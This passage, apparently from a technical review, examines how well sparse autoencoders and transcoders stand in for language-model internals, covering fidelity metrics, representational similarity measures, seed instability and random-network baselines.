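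The rise of 0.4 is also larger than it looks. The typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token falls by a third. The rise can also be converted into training compute. If loss falls with compute $C$ as $C^{-0.05}$, roughly the rate that an early OpenAI study of scaling estimated, then raising the loss from 2.5 to 2.9 is equivalent to dividing compute by $(2.9/2.5)^{20}\approx19$. The spliced network would predict text about as well as one trained with 5% of the compute. The exact figure depends heavily on the assumed exponent, but a reduction of this size is plausible. In 2024, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI spliced a 16-million-feature SAE into GPT-4 and found that the resulting loss matched that of a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

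*Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees*, a personal research log from February 2026, normalises the loss in a third way. Its score is $2-L_{\text{spliced}}/L_{\text{orig}}$, which is 1 if the loss stays the same and 0 if it doubles. The example above scores 84% on this scale. The same rise in loss for the same SAE can therefore be correctly reported as 96%, 84% or 80%, so a reader who sees only the percentage can't compare it with anyone else's. Reporting the raw losses would avoid this problem.

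### Scores for single layers

The log trained SAEs on several sizes of Pythia, a family of small open language models, and compared their reconstruction scores with their effect on the loss. Each SAE in this table allowed 8 active features per token at a middle layer:

| | Pythia-70M, layer 3 | Pythia-410M, layer 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error per token | 43.7 | 161.3 |
| Total variance per token | 226.7 | 4,131.1 |
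| $R^2$ | 81% | 96% |
| Rise in loss after the splice | 66% | 76.5% |

The SAE for the larger network explains nearly all of the variance and scores higher than the SAE for the smaller network, even though its squared error is nearly four times as large. It scores higher because variance explained divides the error by the total variance, and the larger network's activations vary about 18 times as much. The larger network's SAE does worse than the smaller one's on measures that don't divide by the total variance, such as the angle between the original and rebuilt vectors.

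This experiment is small, and the difference between the two losses is less certain than it looks in the table. The confidence intervals overlap, there was one training run per setting, and 10 million tokens was too little training for many of the features to become active. With 100 million tokens and 32 active features, the order reversed, and the loss rose 10% in the smaller network and 8% in the larger. The results therefore don't establish that larger networks are harder for SAEs to preserve, but they do show that $R^2$ tracks behaviour only loosely. Training the 8-feature SAE for Pythia-70M on 50 million tokens instead of 10 million raised $R^2$ only from 81% to 86%, but halved the rise in loss from 66% to 33%.

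Larger collections of SAEs show a similar gap. Research groups have released SAEs for whole families of open models, including Gemma Scope for Google's Gemma 2, Llama Scope for Meta's Llama 3.1 and Qwen-Scope for Alibaba's Qwen3. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate release for Qwen3, with SAEs trained on every layer of the 1.7-billion-parameter model. Each SAE had about 16,000 or 65,000 features, with a target of 80 or 160 active at once. Doubling that target hardly changed the variance explained, but it generally improved the loss.

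He and colleagues also found large differences between layers. The SAEs for the residual stream and the MLP outputs preserved most of the model's performance in the first two layers, did much worse in layers 2 to 4 (counting from zero), and gradually improved after that. They still explained a substantial share of the variance in almost every layer. An average over the whole model would hide the dip in performance, so anyone studying layer 3 would need the score for that layer. He and colleagues suggest that the model mixes features more strongly in layers 2 to 4, but they didn't test that explanation.

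### What SAEBench found

SAEBench is the broadest comparison of fidelity with other properties people want from an SAE. Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs of seven designs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 8 of Pythia-160M. The SAEs had roughly 4,000 to 65,000 features, with between 20 and 1,000 of them active. Each SAE was scored on eight metrics, one of which is the trade-off between sparsity and fidelity.

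Some of the others test whether features separate concepts that people can name. In one, the researchers train a classifier to recognise people's professions from biographies in which profession and gender go together, so the classifier learns to use gender as well. They then zero a few SAE features that seem to represent gender. If those features isolate gender, the classifier should get better at recognising professions. Another test checks for feature absorption. A feature for "starts with S" might be active on 95% of the words that start with S but not on the rest, because more specific features are active instead. The sparsity penalty encourages this because it is smaller when one feature is active than when two are.

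With fewer than 100 active features on Gemma-2-2B, the BatchTopK design (which keeps only the strongest activations across a batch of tokens) had the best fidelity, and the original ReLU design had the worst. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn coarse and fine features together in a nested dictionary, came fifth out of seven. Yet they did best at separating concepts, and they had the best results on five of the eight metrics in the usual range of 40 to 200 active features.

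Larger dictionaries generally raised loss recovered for every design, but they also made absorption worse, though only slightly for Matryoshka. So for most designs, the SAE that resembled the network more closely, as measured by loss recovered, had features that isolated concepts less well.

Most designs had about the same fidelity scores between 100 and 500 active features, but they aren't interchangeable. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues that each type of encoder assumes something about how the network arranges concepts, and tends to miss concepts that are arranged differently. A dictionary can also keep changing after its score stops improving. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* reports that, in one small transformer trained on modular arithmetic, reconstruction loss levelled off by epoch 20, while dictionaries from separate training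 runs kept growing more alike for over 1,000 epochs.

Karvonen and colleagues list several limits of their tests. The advantage of Matryoshka SAEs on the gender-and-profession test didn't appear on Pythia-160M, perhaps because such a small model represents those concepts weakly. Most of an SAE's features have no human label, so tests like these cover only a fraction of them. They also chose not to combine the eight metrics into one score because any weighting would be arbitrary, a problem Weisberg's formula shares.

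They call the sparsity-fidelity trade-off "necessary but not sufficient" for evaluating SAEs. Their results support the claim that it isn't sufficient. Whether fidelity is necessary depends on what is being claimed about the SAE. If an SAE reconstructs activations poorly, we can't claim that it lists everything in an activation, but one of its features might still track something real.

### Replacing every MLP at once

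Scores for a single layer are inflated because the rest of the network is still the original, so a full replacement model is a harder test. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders on an 18-layer language model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. A Haiku transcoder with 30 million features, and an average of 235 active per token, had an error of 21.7%.

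Barez and colleagues report top-token agreement on about half of prompts, a figure that comes from the 18-layer model with its largest transcoder. For that test, Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, to leave out boring tokens. So 50% isn't the agreement rate on ordinary text, where many tokens are easy to predict.

An 11.5% error leads to disagreement half the time partly because errors compound. The 18-layer model has MLPs in 17 of its layers. If each replacement had an independent 4% chance of ruining the prediction, all 17 would leave it intact only $0.96^{17}\approx50\%$ of the time. (This is only an illustration, since real errors aren't independent.) The transcoders were also trained on the original network's activations, but inside the replacement model, later ones receive activations that earlier ones have distorted,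 which are unlike their training data.

The local replacement model matches the original by construction, so it is more useful to measure how much of its output comes from error terms, which correct for what the transcoders can't explain. Ameisen and colleagues trace influence backwards from the output and measure the share that leads to the prompt rather than to an error term. For one example prompt, this "replacement score" was 0.61 with cross-layer transcoders, meaning that about 39% of the influence came from error terms, and 0.37 with ordinary transcoders, which handle each layer separately. A more lenient score, which gives partial credit for the inputs to important features, was 0.80 and 0.78 respectively.

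Better agreement wouldn't show whether the steps are right either. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* gives a toy case from 2026 in which the transcoders match the network's behaviour through different steps.

### What the reconstructions leave out

In 2024, Wes Gurnee tested whether an SAE's errors affect a network like random noise by replacing activations with either the SAE's reconstruction or a random vector at the same distance from the original. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) reports that the SAE's errors raised the loss more than random errors of the same size, so even a small reconstruction error may matter.

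For a small error $\delta$, the change in loss is roughly $g^\top\delta$, where $g$ is the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes along each direction. An error perpendicular to $g$ barely changes the loss, while one of the same length along $g$ can raise it a lot. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random error is nearly perpendicular to any given direction. $R^2$ depends only on the length of the error, so it gives errors of the same length the same score, whatever their direction.

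Later experiments made the result look less alarming. Engels and colleagues recount follow-up work by Stefan Heimersheim with Jake Mendel and with Daniel Lee, which replaced the random errors with errors that pointed along the difference between two real activations. With that baseline, the gap disappeared. This suggests that networks respond strongly to the directions along which their activations vary, and that SAE errors lie along such directions while random noise mostly doesn't. If so, SAE errors are not unusually harmful. Still, anyone who pictures a 10% error as 10% random noise will underestimate its effect.

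Engels and colleagues then studied the errors themselves, using existing SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They used linear regression to predict each error from the original activation. Depending on the SAE, this explained 70% to 95% of the variation in the error's size. It explained 15% to 72% of the variation in the error vector itself, and typically about half. The errors therefore have a lot of structure. Smaller and larger SAEs also tended to fail on the same tokens.

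Engels and colleagues split each error into the part that the regression could predict, which they call linear error, and the part it couldn't, which they call nonlinear error. Both parts damaged the network's predictions roughly in proportion to their size. New SAEs trained separately on each part left 59% of the variance unexplained for nonlinear error and 54% for linear error, and the features learned from nonlinear error were about five percentage points less interpretable by an automated test. More importantly, in the middle layers of Gemma 2, nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew, as long as the number of active features was fixed. Engels and colleagues infer that linear error contains features the SAE hasn't learned yet, while much of the nonlinear error may not consist of sparse linear features.

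If they are right, making this kind of dictionary bigger will never close the gap. But the inference assumes that a trend continues beyond the SAEs they had, and in other layers nonlinear error did fall somewhat with size. They also tried a slower, more careful search for the best code for each activation, which reduced the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5% but barely changed the nonlinear part.

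Ameisen and colleagues found the same problem in their 2025 work on replacement models. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a malware request with scrambled letters and odd capitalisation, and it refused. When they tried to trace the refusal back through the prompt, nearly everything at the scrambled words was an error term, so they couldn't see where the refusal came from. They think the transcoders did badly because the prompt was so unlike ordinary text. An average score on ordinary text would not reveal this failure. This case matters more to anyone using surrogates for safety, because attackers write unusual prompts.

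### Comparing whole representations

All the measures so far compare a reconstruction with an activation coordinate by coordinate, or compare outputs. Neither kind works for comparing the internal states of two separately trained networks, because output comparisons leave out internal states, and coordinate 7 in one network has no particular relation to coordinate 7 in the other. To compare networks with each other or with brain recordings, researchers use measures that compare how a whole set of inputs is arranged within each system.

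Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced representational similarity analysis (RSA) in neuroscience in 2008. Researchers show the same $n$ inputs to two systems and record each system's activations. For each system, they calculate the distance between the activations for every pair of inputs, which gives an $n\times n$ table. The RSA score is the correlation between the two tables. It is high if inputs that are close together in one system are also close together in the other.

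Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Simon Kornblith and colleagues proposed for neural networks in 2019, is closely related. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the two systems' activations, with one row per input and every column shifted to have an average of zero. The linear version is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1.

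Rotating or uniformly rescaling either set of activations changes neither RSA (with correlation as the comparison) nor CKA. This makes them useful for comparing different networks but poor tests of a surrogate. Suppose activations have an average of zero and a broken SAE returns $-h$ for every activation $h$. This preserves all the distances between inputs, so RSA and CKA both give a perfect 1. But variance explained is $1-4=-300\%$, and splicing these reconstructions into the network would presumably ruin the network's performance.

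A small made-up case shows two further problems. Let each input have two properties, $a$ and $b$, each equal to 1 or −1, and use all four combinations. Three networks represent the inputs with two numbers each, and each computes its output from the second number:

| Network | Activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| A | $(10a,\ b)$ | $b$ |
| B | $(10a,\ ab)$ | $ab$ |
| C | $(a,\ 10b)$ | $b$ |

Networks A and B compute different functions, and their outputs agree on only half the inputs. Their CKA is $160{,}000/160{,}016$, or 0.9999, because both represent $a$ very strongly, and this dominates the score. RSA with an ordinary correlation also gives more than 0.999. With a rank correlation, which many researchers prefer, it falls to 0.5, because ranks don't reflect how tiny the differences are. Networks A and C compute exactly the same function, but their CKA is $3{,}200/160{,}016$, or 0.02. They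 differ only in how strongly they represent each property, which can be undone by adjusting the next layer's weights.

By this measure, A is almost identical to the network it disagrees with and has almost nothing in common with the one it always agrees with. Studies have found both kinds of error in larger networks. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (2022), MohammadReza Davari and colleagues showed that moving a subset of the activations can change CKA greatly even when a linear classifier could still separate the classes just as well. They also altered networks to change their CKA scores without substantially changing what the networks did.

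In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (2022), Marin Dujmović and colleagues found the opposite error. They built systems that relied on provably different features of images and still got high RSA scores between them, because the features occurred together in the test images. The scores also depended on which images they used, so the problem is one of sampling as well as measurement. If every cow in the test set stands on grass, a system that detects cows and one that detects grass will group the pictures in much the same way.

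*Representation Biases*, a 2025 paper by Andrew Lampinen and colleagues, explains why trained networks might often resemble the toy case. It builds on earlier experiments in which networks learned to compute both simple and complicated features of their inputs. Even when a network computed both equally well, the simple features often accounted for much more of the variation in its activations. RSA, principal component analysis and regression then mostly pick up the simple features. Two networks can therefore look alike because they share the simple features, even if they handle the complicated ones differently. The paper's extreme example is homomorphic encryption, which does arithmetic on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. A system that worked this way would compute the right quantities, but its internal states would look nothing like them.

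## Can a surrogate score well and still misdescribe the network?

A surrogate can score well and still misdescribe the network, and one example is small enough to check by hand. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Chris Olah (2025), an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, trained a transcoder on a layer whose mechanism he already knew. The transcoder learned a feature that has no counterpart in the layer. Olah presents this as a preliminary note, to be taken about as seriously as a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting, but the example relies on few assumptions.

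### A transcoder that memorises

The layer takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each. It uses two neurons per number:

$$y_i=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

If $x_i$ is $-0.4$, the first neuron gives 0 and the second gives 0.4. Each output depends on only one input. When Olah trained a transcoder on lists whose entries were either zero or random numbers between −1 and 1, the transcoder learned almost exactly these neurons as its features.

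He then made one particular input, $p=(1,1,1,0,0,\ldots)$, appear over and over in the transcoder's training data. The transcoder developed a new feature that adds

$$p\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\,p\cdot x-b)$$

to the output. This "datapoint feature" becomes active on $p$ and writes $p$. The layer itself treats $p$ like any other input, so the transcoder had memorised something that the layer had not.

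Suppose, for illustration, that $\lambda=1$ and $b=2$. On $p$, the first three entries add up to 3, so the datapoint feature has strength 1 and writes $(1,1,1,0,\ldots)$, which is the correct answer. The faithful solution also gets $p$ right, but it needs three active features. Olah used a sparsity penalty that roughly counts active features, so it favors the datapoint feature, which reduces the count by two whenever $p$ appears. If $p$ makes up 5% of the training data, the average number of active features falls by 0.1.

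Two conditions are therefore necessary for this kind of memorisation. The training data must contain a repeated input, and the training objective must reward sparsity. When Olah varied the amount of repetition and the strength of the penalty, the product of the two determined whether datapoint features formed. (If the layer had memorised $p$ too, the same feature would be faithful.)

The transcoder's ordinary features also changed. The three that would normally respond to the first three entries became inactive on $p$. A feature that responds to $x_1$ alone but not to $p$ has to subtract something for $x_2$ or $x_3$, and no neuron in the layer does that.

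This barely affects a reconstruction score because the transcoder's output on $p$ is correct. The error appears on inputs near $p$. Given $(0.7,1,1,0,\ldots)$, the layer returns it unchanged. The made-up datapoint feature has strength 0.7 on that input, so if no other feature is active, the transcoder returns $(0.7,0.7,0.7,0,\ldots)$.

### Matching the Jacobian

Olah's proposed remedy is to make the transcoder respond to small changes in the input as the layer does. The Jacobian, the matrix of these responses, has one row for each output and one column for each input. For the first three entries at $p$, the layer and the made-up datapoint feature give

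$$J_{\text{layer}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad J_{\text{transcoder}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The layer and the transcoder have identical outputs at $p$, but their Jacobians differ. In the layer, the first output depends only on the first input, while in the transcoder it depends equally on all three.

Jacobian matching adds a penalty for this difference to the training loss:

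$$\|J_{\text{layer}}-J_{\text{transcoder}}\|_F^2.$$

Here the penalty is 6, one for each wrong entry. Computing whole Jacobians would take far too much computation for a real MLP, so Olah estimates the penalty by comparing how the MLP and its surrogate respond to a change in a random direction. In the toy problem, the penalty eliminated the datapoint feature, though the three ordinary features remained slightly inaccurate.

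However, a transcoder can score well and still misdescribe the network by learning features with large weights and very negative biases. These features are barely active but still contribute a lot to the Jacobian. A penalty on total activation strength does little to prevent this, while a penalty closer to a count of active features works better.

Superposition makes it hard to say how closely a transcoder should match a network's Jacobian. If the network spreads one feature over ten neurons that also help to represent other things, Olah expects the Jacobian to contain one large component for that feature and nine small ones that are side effects of sharing neurons. A good transcoder should leave out the side effects, so it shouldn't match the Jacobian perfectly.

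The Jacobian also describes what a layer computes, not how it computes it. The expression $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-x$ equals the absolute value of $x$, so it has the same Jacobian as Olah's two neurons wherever the Jacobian exists. Olah argues that tracking the Jacobian of a ReLU layer across many inputs still reveals most of what is meaningful about the weights, because the Jacobian is a sum with one term for each active neuron, built from that neuron's input and output weights. It leaves out only arbitrary details, such as the order of the neurons. This defence is reasonable for a single layer, but it doesn't extend to a whole deep network, where the Jacobian combines many steps.

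Olah gives another reason not to be too pessimistic. Each transcoder has to predict the network's real state after a single nonlinear step, which limits how much its mechanism can differ from the network's. Similarly, two sorting programs may return the same list through different steps, but if their memory must also match after every step, they are probably the same program. This argument is good evidence against large differences in mechanism that span several layers, though it can't rule out errors inside one layer, such as the datapoint feature. It is also weaker for cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to many later layers at once and skip the steps in between.

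### Recovering a dictionary that the researchers wrote

Olah is less worried about SAEs. He argues that an SAE is a valid way to understand what the activations contain if its features each stand for one thing and explain the activations. At worst, he thinks, the description will be awkward for studying computation. That seems too generous if people read an SAE as a list of the features the network uses. To test that reading, researchers need activations whose true features they know.

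In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) chose 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the true features and built each artificial activation from about 20 of them. They then trained four SAE designs on these activations, giving each the right dictionary size and the right target for the number of active features. They counted a true feature as recovered if some dictionary entry had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular).

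In the more realistic version, some features were much more common than others. All four SAE designs had similar reconstruction scores, explaining about 71% of the variance, but they recovered very different shares of the true features. TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features on every input, recovered 43%, while the other three recovered only 7 to 9%, almost all of them common ones.

The gap was wider when every feature was equally common. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features, while BatchTopK, whose limit holds only across a batch, recovered 3 of 3,200 and explained about two-thirds of the variance. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's stricter limit leaves training less room to find alternative solutions.

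This was a difficult test. In 100 dimensions, 20 active features produce interference of about $\sqrt{20/100}\approx0.45$ along the direction of any other feature, almost half the strength of a typical active one. With nearly 3,200 inactive features, dozens will by chance look as strong as an active one to an encoder that only measures projections. The 71% score also isn't especially high, so the results don't show what an SAE with nearly perfect reconstruction would recover.

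Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran an easier version with 512 features in 256 dimensions and about 5 active at once. Ordinary SAEs recovered the features almost perfectly when the sparsity penalty was within a certain range. So SAEs can find the true features when there aren't too many and the settings are right. In a language model, nobody knows how many features there are, so it's hard to tell whether the settings are right.

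Both tests check the representation claim on artificial activations that no network computed. Olah's toy checks the computation claim, but on a single layer much simpler than anything in a language model.

### The same network, different features

Researchers can't count the true features in a language model, but they can train several SAEs on it and check whether the SAEs agree. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order. The SAEs in each pair differed only in the random seed, which sets their initial weights.

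The order of entries in a dictionary is arbitrary, so an algorithm first paired them up to make the pairs as similar as possible overall, once using the encoder's directions and once using the decoder's. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both. The proportion of shared features was 42% for SAEs with about 32,000 features on an MLP of Pythia-160M, and 30% for SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B.

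A cosine of 0.7 is not a demanding threshold. It allows an angle of about 45 degrees, so even "shared" features can differ noticeably.

Training more SAEs doesn't solve the problem quickly. Paulo and Belrose trained nine on Pythia-160M, and about 35% of a typical SAE's features had no match in any of the other eight. Rarely active features were the most likely to have no match. Many of the unmatched features were still easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description predicted its activity well, but the closest available feature in another SAE was almost perpendicular to it.

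Agreement depends on the SAE. Larger dictionaries and more active features reduced it, and longer training increased it. Older ReLU SAEs agreed more than TopK ones, and earlier studies had found over 90% agreement between small ReLU SAEs on GPT-2. TopK's instability is a little surprising given how well it did on artificial activations. Perhaps real activations are less like sparse sums of fixed directions than the artificial ones.

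Researchers also have to check that the SAEs they compare started from different seeds. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in its Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed, so agreement between those SAEs may partly reflect the shared seed.

Dictionaries of different sizes also contain different features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, inserted features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some improved the smaller SAE's performance by adding information it had missed, which suggests that a small dictionary is incomplete. Others could replace features that the smaller SAE already had. Leask and colleagues then trained a second SAE to decompose the larger dictionary's features and found that many were combinations of features from a smaller dictionary. So the larger dictionary isn't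 a list of basic units either, and making a dictionary bigger doesn't show what the basic units are.

The amount of training data matters too. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. For Gemma-2-2B they found:

| SAE design | Training tokens | Same partner in both pairings | Also at least 0.7 similar |
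|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |
| ReLU | 5 million | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| ReLU | 25 million | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85.3% | 47.3% |

Training on the smallest token budget came fairly close to the reference on loss recovered, and training on 25 million tokens generally came very close. But at 25 million tokens, five out of six BatchTopK features still failed the similarity test. A lab that stopped training when the reconstruction score levelled off would report features that more data would have changed.

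These figures may even overstate how consistent the SAEs are. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues list, the matching features have the same index in both dictionaries. That would be very unlikely unless both runs started from the same random weights. If they did, runs with different seeds would probably have agreed less.

They also prove that SAEs trained on smaller and larger samples will eventually agree if four conditions hold. The runs must share an objective, the samples must be large enough to represent it, training must find the best solution, and every best solution must contain the same features. More data reduces sampling error, but it can't ensure the last condition, which is called identifiability.

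Two SAE dictionaries can both be right about particular features if each is incomplete, and the interpretable features that appear in only one run support this view. But if people read each SAE's list of active features as a full account of an activation, the lists conflict, as the two codes for $(3,4)$ did.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) give a more hopeful account in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. Features that reappear across seeds carry most of the information that matters for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable features have little individual effect and mostly respond to rare, superficial patterns in the text, but together they occupy low-dimensional regions of activation space that reappear from run to run. This could happen if, for example, a network represented the time of day as a position on a clock face. One SAE might divide the circle into features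 for 12, 3, 6 and 9 o'clock, and another into features for 1, 4, 7 and 10, so the two would share no features even though both covered the same circle.

If Gerasimov and colleagues are right, a claim about the circle can be well supported even when a claim about the "3 o'clock feature" isn't. People mostly publish and label individual features, so they would have to change what they report.

### Interpretable features in random networks

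Agreement between runs would not be enough to show that a feature reflects something the network learned. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing, and found that the features looked surprisingly interpretable.

They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version they replaced all of a trained model's weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance. In another they kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that stand for each token at the input, and randomised the rest. They also used the models as they were before training. As a control, they gave each token in the trained model a fresh random vector every time it appeared, so "dog" had no consistent meaning even at the input.

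Heap and colleagues scored each feature by having a language model describe it from examples of text where it was active, then use that description to tell correctly highlighted examples from incorrectly highlighted ones. On the largest Pythia model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the control did little better than guessing. Variance explained showed broadly similar patterns.

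Results differed by model size and kind of data. Random networks scored relatively low in the smaller Pythia models, and earlier work on one-layer transformers had found that these scores distinguished trained networks from random ones. Another study found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing transformers than from random ones. The result therefore doesn't apply to every network, but it does apply to the largest language models tested.

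Why would a random network have interpretable features? Probably because text already has structure, and random weights don't destroy it. Suppose an input is a sparse sum of a few concepts, $x=Dz$, where $z$ is mostly zeros and the columns of $D$ are directions. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx=(WD)z.$$

The random layer changes the directions, but the same few entries of $z$ are active, so an SAE can find them much as it could before. Heap and colleagues also found that random MLPs can make activations look sparser than their inputs, even when the inputs are Gaussian noise. They did not determine which effect matters more in transformers.

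Defenders of SAEs can reasonably reply that a feature active on the word "trainers" in a random network may correctly describe that network's activations, since they do carry information about which word appeared. But it would be a mistake to conclude that the network had learned a concept of trainers. The experiment therefore shows that a high interpretability score is poor evidence for a learned mechanism, though it doesn't refute the representation claim.

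A different measure did distinguish the networks. Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In random networks, most features responded to one token or a handful. In trained networks, the spread increased in later layers, and some features were active on many different tokens but still had accurate descriptions, as people would expect of features that represent abstract concepts.

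### Random dictionaries

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network and randomized parts of the SAE. In one baseline, they fixed the decoder's directions at random values and trained only the encoder. In another, they fixed the encoder's weights, so training could change only the activation thresholds and the decoder. In a third, each decoder direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

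On a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, SAEs of the third kind did nearly as well as fully trained ones. With 160 active features, they explained 79% of the variance and scored 0.88 for interpretability, compared with 85% and 0.90 for the fully trained SAEs. They also did as well or better on a test of editing facts, such as getting the model to place Paris in Japan without changing the language Parisians speak. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good scores on the usual metrics aren't enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

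The conclusion is probably right, but the third baseline is less random than it sounds. Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, and two random directions in that space typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Training can therefore bring a direction to a cosine of about 0.6 with almost any new direction while keeping its cosine with its starting point at 0.8, which leaves room for a great deal of learning.

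The fully frozen baselines are a fairer test, and they did noticeably worse on some measures. They explained only 58 to 60% of the variance. With a frozen decoder, the editing score was 0.57 to 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for a fully trained SAE. But on a test of whether a single feature can identify a concept such as sentiment, the frozen decoder matched full training at one sparsity setting, with a score of 0.70. With over 70,000 random directions to choose from, one is likely to line up with the concept by luck, so this score is almost no evidence that training found the right directions. The other scores provide some evidence if people report them next to the baseline.

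### Dead salmon and computational nulls

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analyses found parts of its brain whose activity appeared to predict the emotions in the pictures. The researchers had tested a huge number of locations without correcting for multiple comparisons, so some appeared significant by chance.

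*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem, and lists cases in which saliency maps, probes, SAEs, circuit discovery and causal abstraction all gave plausible explanations of random networks. Its basic remedy is a computational null, a comparison system that lacks the mechanism in question. Researchers apply their whole method to the real network and to $B$ random versions of it. If $T$ measures how well the explanation fits, the p-value is

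$$\hat p=\frac{1+\text{number of random versions with }T_{\text{null}}\ge T_{\text{obs}}}{B+1}.$$

If none of 20 random versions fits as well as the real network, $\hat p=1/21$, or just under 0.05.

The paper tries this on probes, using 100 random versions of the network in each experiment. Probes for sentiment in film reviews did much better than guessing at every layer of BERT, an early language model from Google, but they didn't do significantly better than probes on the random versions at any layer. Probes for parts of speech did significantly better than those on the random versions only at the middle layers. The other layers may still contain the information, since even a random network gives different words different vectors.

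A third experiment predicted the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160M's activations. The embeddings alone gave an $R^2$ of about 0.45, so a good deal about location can be predicted from the names. Random layers lowered this to about 0.38, while the trained layers raised it slightly. By the last layers, the trained and random versions differed by about 25 standard deviations. Training therefore had a real effect, but most of the score came from the embeddings.

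What the test shows depends on the null. Randomising the whole network tests whether training made any difference. Keeping the trained embeddings and randomising the rest, as in the geography experiment, tests what the later layers added. Researchers can also reset a single block, rotate a representation at random, or use a checkpoint from partway through training. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* rightly calls beating a null "a low bar". A surrogate could pass because the trained network has some relevant structure and still be wrong about what that structure is.

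### Respects and degrees, restated

The paper's larger proposal is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. On this view, three choices define what a surrogate is for:

- a distribution $\mu$ over queries, meaning the questions about the network that the surrogate has to answer;
- a class $\mathcal E$ of admissible explanations, such as sparse dictionaries or linear probes;
- a discrepancy measure $D$, which says how wrong an answer is.

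If $q(\mathfrak C)$ is the network's true answer to query $q$, and $S_e(q)$ is the answer from surrogate $e$, the surrogate's risk is its average error:

$$L_\mu(e)=\mathbb E_{q\sim\mu}\big[D(q(\mathfrak C),S_e(q))\big].$$

For a transcoder, each query might be "what does this MLP output here?" at a random position in ordinary text, with squared error as the discrepancy. A query can also be about what would happen if someone changed an activation.

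This restates Giere's "respects and degrees" in a form that people can calculate. The queries are the respects, their probabilities serve as Weisberg's weights, and the discrepancy measures the degree. The approach has the same weakness as those accounts, because a lab can choose queries that favour its own surrogate. The paper recommends only that labs report their choices.

The older accounts leave out the class $\mathcal E$ of admissible explanations, and so the question of whether another explanation in that class would have done just as well. A similarity score can't answer that question. The task is identifiable if exactly one explanation has the lowest risk, ignoring harmless differences such as the order of a dictionary. If several share the lowest risk, the paper says that researchers should report all of them, not just the one their method returned.

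The framework separates four kinds of failure:

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result depends on the sample, the seed or the settings | Features that change as Ghosh and colleagues add data |
| Misspecification | Even the best admissible explanation fits badly | SAE errors that don't shrink as the dictionary grows |
| Non-identifiability | Incompatible explanations fit equally well | Two codes that rebuild one activation perfectly |
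| Mismatch between measure and claim | The score measures something other than what people claim | Interpretability scores that Heap and colleagues found in random networks |

The disagreement between seeds probably combines estimation error with non-identifiability. Agreement rises with longer training and more data, which suggests that some of the disagreement is estimation error. But if Gerasimov and colleagues are right about the shared regions, there may be no best division for further training to reach.

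Preferring the simplest explanation does not always settle such ties, as a small example in the paper shows. A network copies its input $X$, which is 0 or 1, to two components $A$ and $B$, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. Each explanation keeps some components and sets the others to 0. Keeping only $A$, only $B$, or both reproduces the output perfectly. Preferring the smallest explanation rules out the only complete one and leaves a tie between the other two.

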